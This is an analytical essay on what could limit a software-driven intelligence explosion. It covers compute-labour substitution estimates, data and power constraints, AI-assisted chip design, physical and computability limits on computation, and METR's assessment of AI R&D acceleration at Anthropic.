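If a training run takes 90 days on the available chips, cleverer researchers can't shorten it unless they find a more efficient algorithm. Adding researchers doesn't help when one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

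The limit given by Amdahl's law holds only if the slow part of the process stays the same. Good researchers can stop a failing run early, test an idea on a smaller model, or work out in advance that an experiment isn't worth running. How much a shortage of compute slows research therefore depends on how much compute better thinking can replace.

### A formula for replacing compute with labour

Economists call this the *elasticity of substitution*, and they often use the following formula:

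Y = (α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here, Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight given to compute. The parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is above 0, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0, a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of progress, however much labour there is.

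If K is fixed at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, so Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 2. The table shows how much faster progress becomes as labour grows and compute stays fixed, with α = 0.5 throughout.

| ρ | Twice the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 4 |
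| −0.4 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 32 | No ceiling |

Amdahl's law is the case where ρ = −1. The dispute over compute is largely about the value of ρ, and the table shows why it is hard to settle. A laboratory that doubled its staff on the same chips would progress 33% faster if ρ were −1 and 41% faster if it were 0. Few managers could tell those apart, yet if ρ is −1, adding staff can never more than double the pace of progress, while at 0 there is no such cap. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers might show which input is scarcer now, but they would be little help in predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase.

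Raising compute's weight α from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6. The ceiling is also proportional to K, so doubling the number of chips doubles it. A low ρ therefore counts against an explosion based on software alone, but much less against one in which the supply of chips is also growing fast.

### Epoch AI's case and Davidson's reply

Epoch AI argued that, if compute and labour are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute becomes the bottleneck. It cited an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.7 in American manufacturing, which puts the substitution parameter, ρ, at about −0.4. Epoch AI thought a value this low would end an acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold, though it also said nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

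Tom Davidson quotes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research:

- Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, probably because producers reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.
- The studies behind the estimates mostly cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital. Applying them to changes of a thousandfold or more is a huge extrapolation.
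- They measure the effect of having more workers, and leave out workers who become smarter or think faster.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper. If a model of a given ability takes half the compute to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

On the third point, Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times, already slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 that the manufacturing figure implies for unlimited labour. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the manufacturing figure fits AI research badly.

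A sceptic can answer the point about experiments needing less compute by saying that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that this number has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute. Yet software progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument against treating large experiments as indispensable. It's less useful for predicting what happens when total compute stops growing, because total compute grew throughout those years.

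Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute holds progress back only in the later stages of an explosion. The early stages look similar across this range, since ten times the labour speeds progress up by a factor of 2.8 if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 if it is 0. With 1,000 times the labour, the two speed-ups differ by a factor of three. Davidson puts the chance that software efficiency improves 100,000-fold in under a year, without more hardware, at only 10–40%. He bases his view of the maximum speed mostly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, rather than on measurements.

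The formula can also set the ceiling on progress too low, depending on the starting point. A comment under the Alignment Forum's copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a typical employee. With ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, the formula would cap progress in that world at 5.7 times Bob's pace, even with billions of superintelligent researchers. Today's laboratories must already be far beyond that. The calculation goes wrong because Bob's world is short of labour and has compute to spare. Any ceiling for today's laboratories also depends on which input they are short of now, and compute has been growing much faster than staff.

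### What laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor can probably replace each other easily.

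Using a simple model, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, at 2.58. This means that a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages goes with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. With σ above 1, the model sets no ceiling on how far research output can grow as labor is added, even if compute stays fixed.

The other model counts the experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

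The two models therefore give opposite answers from the same data, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, 1:3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. By contrast, an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs at only 10%.

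The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.893. They describe their results as similar across such checks, but a σ below 1 brings back a ceiling, though a high one, at about 325 times the present pace if α = 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

σ also affects how high the returns to research, r, must be for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as in the simplest growth equation. If σ is below 1, the acceleration stops however high r is, except in the unlikely case that human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

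If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly 1, a shortage of compute reduces the returns to adding labour but doesn't impose a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill estimate that laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on staff. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, adding labour alone brings only a third of the returns of increasing both. Their central estimate of r for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and those for other fields also drop below 1. A shortage of compute could therefore make the feedback fade even without a hard ceiling.

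### Do discoveries on small models work on large ones?

Researchers can save much compute if an improvement found on a small model also works on a large one. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that took the most compute to find and validate. If this remains true, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could make many small discoveries but miss the important ones.

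Using a discovery can also take more compute. Cunningham and colleagues write that 2025 research by Gundlach and others showed that algorithmic progress has mainly benefited large models. They illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a model's capability equals its training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, the quality of its algorithms. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing. A laboratory could then have the design for a far better system but not enough chips to benefit from it.

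But Cunningham and colleagues also point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at that scale, and we can't tell from the past record how many they would find. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments that would help, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and testing small-scale discoveries on large models, though only a few companies can afford the large-scale tests.

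### What AI researchers expect

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about what might hold back recursive self-improvement. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits.

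Interviewees raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Fifteen people distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce many ideas. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

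These counts show which concerns come readily to mind, but they can't establish which limit is strongest. The researchers did not randomly select the 182 people they invited, and they let participants raise constraints in their own words. The interviews also predate most of the 2026 advances in coding agents.

Ten interviewees said a company with an AI that was very good at research might keep it for its own use, because chips that serve customers can't be used for research. Agents and experiments also compete for chips in an automated laboratory, so running more of one means running less of the other unless the laboratory gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

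### Data, electricity and chips

Whether data will hold AI back depends partly on where past software progress came from. Cunningham and colleagues describe two opposing views. Ho and others argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models get more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would keep easing a data shortage. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would mean that AI has to improve the data as well as the code. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

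AI can supply some kinds of data more easily than others. Filtering bad text out of web pages seems to bring a one-time gain, because the worst material can be removed only once. Laboratories can keep producing new tasks for reinforcement learning, and models could help design them, especially where a program can check the answers. Laboratories publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders can't calculate how soon a shortage of it might slow progress.

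The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The compute used to train notable models grew faster, at four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024. If both rates continued, a leading training run's share of the world's AI compute would rise by 20–50% a year. That share can't rise indefinitely, so growth in training compute would eventually have to slow to the pace of chip supply.

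Chips also need electricity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI was short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space. This is why OpenAI cares so much about how much work a chip does per watt. In October 2025 it agreed to deploy chips from the designer AMD that would together draw 6 gigawatts, with the first gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

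Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years. They also mention an argument that the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI. Each of these limits could slow the growth of compute just when automated research made more of it useful, though none would hold compute at today's level.

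### Slower loops through hardware

AI could also help relieve the shortage of compute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*: AI can improve software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. A *software* explosion needs only better software. An *AI-technology* explosion also needs better chip designs, and a *full-stack* explosion needs growing chip production as well.

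The hardware loops can raise K in the substitution formula, and so raise any limit set by compute. But each cycle takes much longer than in the software loop, because new chips have to be manufactured and installed in data centres. Increasing production also requires building factories, the machines inside them and the power supply.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how long it takes to develop new hardware. According to Peddie's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, work began from scratch in mid-2024, and the finished design went to the manufacturer about 16 months later, in November 2025. OpenAI (2026) gives a shorter figure of nine months from design to production, presumably because it starts counting later. Either is fast for a first chip. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that OpenAI expected only small deployments in late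 2026 and a wider rollout in 2027. A model that improved the design in early 2025 would have several successors before most of the chips were running.

Jalapeño also can't complete the self-improvement loop by itself. It runs finished models and isn't designed to train new ones, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Jalapeño could still free other chips for training, or run more copies of an AI that does research.

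Long delays limit growth even if each cycle amplifies the last. In Burtsev's example, lengthening the cycle from six months to two years would cut maximum growth from 44% a year to about 10%.

### How much has AI improved chip designs?

In November 2026, OpenAI published its most detailed claims so far, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. Its models rewrote parts of the code that describes the circuits in AMD's next flagship graphics chip. OpenAI reports gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area combined over designs that engineers had already heavily optimised. It describes this as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture, and has confirmed gains below 10% on parts of an upcoming processor.

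The models also helped design the Jalapeño chip. OpenAI's team estimates that the changes cut circuit area by about 13% in the unit that runs many calculations in parallel and by 10% in the unit that does matrix arithmetic. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed that these changes work.

The gains apply to individual blocks of circuitry, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips*, so a 14% gain in one block doesn't make the whole graphics chip 14% faster. The claim is "up to" 14%, so that figure is the best result, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined power, performance and area into one percentage. OpenAI also has a financial interest in AMD's success, because their 2025 deal gave it an option to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, according to StartupCafe's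 *OpenAI (ChatGPT) cumpără capacitate de calcul pentru inteligență artificială*.

If the whole chip did 14% more work for the same electricity, which is a generous assumption, a laboratory limited by power would eventually get 14% more compute. The world's supply of compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, so it grows by that much in about six weeks. The saving would be valuable to a company that spends billions on chips, but it would add little to the feedback unless later models kept finding gains of this size.

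OpenAI tested whether newer models are better at improving processor designs, using two small open-source cores. Each model had to redesign a core to execute more instructions per second, and scored zero if the new design gave wrong outputs or took up more than 16 times the original area. With about 112,000 tokens per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on both.

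All five models did better when they designed a core from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI says this may be partly because they could leave out features that the test didn't reward, such as performance counters. The area limit was also very loose, allowing the core to grow sixteenfold, and the speeds were software estimates, not measurements from manufactured chips. The results suggest that better models are better at designing chips, which a hardware loop needs, but designing a small core with that much spare area is much easier than designing a commercial graphics chip.

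## What limits do physics and the theory of computation set?

Better chips and more factories can ease a shortage of compute, but physics limits how much calculation any machine can do with a given amount of energy, matter and space. Other limits come from mathematics and would apply even to a machine with unlimited hardware.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

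E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Under the laws of physics, the information about its earlier value can't vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

Logic gates in today's best chips typically use about 100,000 times this minimum, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026). No chip will reach it exactly, because it applies only to an ideal process that runs infinitely slowly, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains.

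Cooling the machine saves little energy overall. At 0.015 degrees above absolute zero, erasing a bit needs 20,000 times less energy than at room temperature. But pumping heat from something that cold into a room takes at least 20,000 joules of work for each joule removed, which cancels the saving.

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. Anyone who knows the output of a NOT gate can work out its input, but an AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps are enough for any computation, so in principle computation doesn't have to produce heat. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy, but using them widely would mean substantially redesigning chips. Correcting errors would still require erasing bits.

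### Speed, memory and size

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinct state to another, which is shorter when the system has more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Converting all of the kilogram to energy gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, although Lloyd notes that critics found mistakes in Bremermann's reasoning.

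Dividing the work differently doesn't raise the limit. If the computer spreads its energy over twice as many gates, each gate runs half as fast.

Energy and volume also limit memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of mass in a one-litre sphere, this limit is about 10⁴² bits, but Lloyd estimates that matter and radiation in that space could store only about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

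Nobody could build this machine with any known technology. Its memory would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's power output. For ordinary matter that stores one bit per atom, Lloyd's estimate falls to about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, still more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the speed of a current AI chip.

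The speed of light already affects chip design. In one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, light travels only 16 centimetres. A signal would need about 43 milliseconds, or 78 million of those cycles, to cross a computer the size of the Earth. Such a computer could still do an enormous amount of work, but its distant parts would have to work largely independently and exchange results occasionally, rather than operate as a single mind.

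Packing the parts closer together makes heat harder to remove. If a solid cube of chips doubles in width, it contains eight times as many chips but has only four times the surface, so each square metre has to shed twice as much heat. Designers can slow the chips down or leave gaps for coolant, but gaps lengthen the signal delays between chips.

### How much room do today's chips have?

Energy use is likely to limit computing long before Lloyd's bounds do. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how energy-efficient CMOS chips, the kind used today, could become. They added up the least energy plausibly needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and found that leakage current would probably add little. Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 207 times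 better than the H100 after adjusting for precision. The standard deviation is roughly a factor of five in either direction.

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so a newer chip allows a more direct comparison. NVIDIA lists 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for its Rubin chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power draw at roughly 1.8 kilowatts. That is 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The table compares this figure with the limits and with a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026).

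| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Limit for present chip technology, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer's limit, 8-bit | About 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The figure for the brain assumes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. This estimate is very rough because nobody knows how many chip operations would do the work of one synapse.

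Under Ho and colleagues' estimate of the limit, present chip technology could become about 240 times more energy-efficient at 4-bit operations, or about 130 times at 16-bit ones. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace, chips would reach the estimated limit in about 15 years. The estimate doesn't cover reversible, analog or optical computing, so a different technology could exceed this limit.

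*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, calculates the Landauer figure in the table by assuming that one 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. That limit leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold gain in energy efficiency over current chips. The note also estimates that chip production could use 100,000 times more energy on Earth, mostly from solar power, and a further billion times more if solar panels in space captured all the Sun's output.

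The note's weakest estimate is a trillion-fold gain from better software. It starts from a guess that training GPT-6 would take 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, then multiplies this by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ for possible improvements on the brain's algorithms and education. There must be some limit, because a computer with a fixed memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, but this calculation gives little indication of where it is.

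### When more compute hardly helps

Suppose a program plans ahead by checking every possible sequence of actions, with 30 options at each step. Planning one step further takes 30 times as much computation, and planning four steps further takes 810,000 times as much. Forethought's largest hardware estimates, which assume Landauer-limited chips running on all the Sun's power, together allow about 10²⁰ times more compute, enough to plan only 13 or 14 steps further.

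The usual reply is that good methods don't search exhaustively. The number of routes between two cities is astronomical, yet a navigation program quickly finds the shortest, because every part of the shortest route must be the shortest route between its endpoints. A chess program can ignore a whole family of moves once it has found one strong answer to them, which in the best case doubles how far ahead it can look. AlphaGo Zero learned which moves were worth considering.

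These methods work because the problems have patterns. A randomly chosen 256-bit encryption key has no pattern, so unless the cipher has a flaw, an attacker can only guess among about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A machine that tried 10⁴⁰ keys a second, Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter, would need more than 10²⁹ years to try them all.

The reply can also fail when a problem requires the exact answer in every case. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed to work out perfect play in chess grows exponentially as the game is generalised to larger boards, whatever the method. Most computer scientists believe that many scheduling and routing problems are similar, though nobody has proved it. Good approximate answers are often much easier to find, and they are usually enough.

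Researchers have so far found many improvements to AI by using patterns to guide their search, without trying every possible program. But we don't know how long those patterns will continue to help.

### What thinking can't find out

In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a million times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 40 days, even for a perfect reasoner.

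Other facts have to be observed. It takes about 10,000 flips to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, and even then an unlucky run could give the wrong answer. Similarly, researchers may need thousands of test questions to find out whether a new training method raises a model's score from 50% to 51%. A better researcher might design a more sensitive test, but would still need to test the method.

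Some problems have no general method of solution. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that stops exactly when the first predicts that it won't, which is a contradiction. For related reasons, no program can always find the shortest program that produces a given output.

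A survey of recursive self-improvement by Chen and colleagues describes a formal result that a system cannot escape this kind of limit by rewriting itself, however much it rewrites. They conclude that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. The distinction is useful, but the limit still leaves a great deal of room for improvement. The first chess programs and the best current language models are all subject to it, despite the enormous difference in what they can do.

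### Hutter on speed and the top of the scale

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argues that greater speed isn't necessarily greater intelligence. If a simulated society and its surroundings all ran a thousand times faster, its members wouldn't notice. If only the thinkers ran faster, they would have more time to consider each observation. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person and gets one experimental result a day has the equivalent of nearly three years to think about each. Its decisions should improve, but Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with so little information.

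*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a similar argument from Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess however fast it thinks. This is a good reason not to assume that speed can replace every ability. The argument is weaker for an AI that can already do research, because a thousand years of competent work can produce ideas that one year wouldn't. Hutter also accepts that the boundary between speed and ability is unclear, since many algorithms give better answers with more computing power.

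Hutter then asks whether intelligence has a maximum. In tic-tac-toe it does, because nothing can play better than a perfect strategy. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching to the end of every game is far beyond any existing computer. To measure intelligence in general, Hutter uses a score between 0 and 1 that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, so real systems can only approach that score.

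The score has this maximum because it averages results that each have a maximum, so it doesn't show that intelligence is close to its limit. The important question is how far below the maximum people are. Hutter doubts that they are close to it but can't rule it out.

Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is implausible, even with better algorithms. This conflicts with Forethought's trillion-fold estimate for software. Hutter gives no calculation for his view, and Forethought's estimate is mostly guesswork, so neither is strong evidence.

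### Yampolskiy's survey of obstacles

Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) collects arguments that self-improving software must reach a limit. Some rest on the physical bounds, unsolvable problems, and Löb's and Rice's theorems, while others concern practical difficulties. A change that makes a system better at chess may make it worse at poker. Small errors that do no immediate harm may build up over generations, much as mutations do. A system might also keep postponing a useful change because making it later would be just as good.

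Matt Mahoney proved a limit on how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself repeatedly with no information from outside. Anyone could reproduce the program's millionth version from the original program and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write. The millionth version therefore contains at most about 20 bits more information than the first, plus a small constant for the instructions.

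The proof limits information rather than skill. Someone could in principle regenerate AlphaGo Zero's weights from the rules of Go, a short training program and a starting value for its random numbers. The trained network therefore contains hardly more information than those three things, but it plays far better than an untrained one. The proof also doesn't apply to a laboratory, because its experiments keep adding information.

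Some of the arguments for such limits are wrong. One is that a program that can't solve a problem can't rewrite itself to solve it, because if it could, it would already have been able to solve the problem. This confuses what a system can do now with what it can learn to do, and would also imply that people who don't speak Portuguese can never learn it.

Yampolskiy also suggests that if intelligence has a maximum, different self-improving systems might all converge on the shortest program that reaches it. But no general method can find the shortest program, so a system can't count on finding it. He concludes that limits exist, but that a system could probably improve enormously before reaching them.

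### Does a distant ceiling mean fast progress?

A limit may have almost no effect until a system gets close to it. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The percentage growth rate of A is k(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate without one. When A is at 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling. The existence of physical limits is therefore a poor argument against an explosion that stops well below them.

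If AI perfected present chip technology tomorrow, energy efficiency would double about eight times and then stop improving until someone developed another technology. In the meantime, further acceleration would have to come from better software or from more chips and power.

But a distant limit is no evidence that progress will be fast, because it doesn't determine how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the earlier growth model, a millionfold gain in software took about seven years with returns to research of 1.25 and 164 years with returns of 0.8, though the limit could be the same in both cases.

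## How much is AI speeding up its own development now?

Those two growth paths differ only in how strongly AI speeds up the work of improving AI. The most detailed outside attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, estimates that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade.

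### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half people working full time (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, counts of merged code, and the company's spending on its own agents. They were not given the chance to try the unreleased models and did not ask to (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

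METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free tokens for its data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and much of a model's progress comes from extra training compute. Doubling the overall pace would therefore probably take a remarkable increase in something else. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

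### How METR measured the pace

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, and gives each model a single score on a common scale. An exam board can similarly compare pupils who sat different papers if enough questions overlap.

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote a comparison by METR, which found that progress on benchmarks in the past year roughly equaled that of the two years before it.

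The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Brinsa points out that it leaves out the choice of which models to include. The method adds uncertainty too, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right, so the estimate depends heavily on how hard the remaining questions are. Suppose one model scores 96% on a test and its successor scores 98%. The successor is only slightly better if the questions that separate them are slightly harder than the rest, but it may be much better if those questions are far harder.

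When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is spread, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez says in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version still gave a figure of around two. The benchmark evidence therefore supports some acceleration fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is nearer 1.5 or 2.5.

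### A steeper trend or one large jump?

Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for this, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. In the invented example, 5 of the year's 19 points would come from the one-off gain and 14 from the underlying trend.

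Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* makes a similar suggestion about Mythos Preview. It cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and says that later models might return to a slower pace. It adds that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests.

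Three unreleased models are evidence against a single jump. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, and METR knew them as Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR dated models by when most employees could use them, so it could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the released models alone could fit a step at Mythos with no other change in pace. Including the newer internal models, however, raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and the steeper trend continues after the step.

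In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the rate of AI progress had not kept climbing. METR's evidence from the internal models, which wasn't public then, weakens any claim that nothing had changed at Anthropic. But it doesn't refute Naam's main point, because a rate that doubled in late 2025 and then stayed at the new level would not have kept climbing.

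Researchers compare how well different growth curves fit the data to tell whether progress has moved to a faster constant rate or keeps accelerating. Epoch AI fits eight curves, starting with a constant rate of progress, and repeats the test with four ways of choosing the data points. One of these draws straight lines between successive record-setting models, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise seem to be progressing faster. A single year of Anthropic models provides little data for such a test, although METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

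METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, using a different method from Ord's. Its possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too large, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Karthik Tadepalli, whose estimates of the returns to research appeared earlier, checked METR's result against public data. Rodriguez says he expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced.

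### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, which would be the simplest explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute use is growing, but it was also growing before October 2025. Growth at the old rate can help explain why progress continued, but not why it sped up. METR's conclusion seems to conflict with Ord's argument, although one unusually large training run could raise scores for a while without changing the longer trend in compute.

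METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but describes this as a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would account for roughly 0.8 of the extra year, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa.

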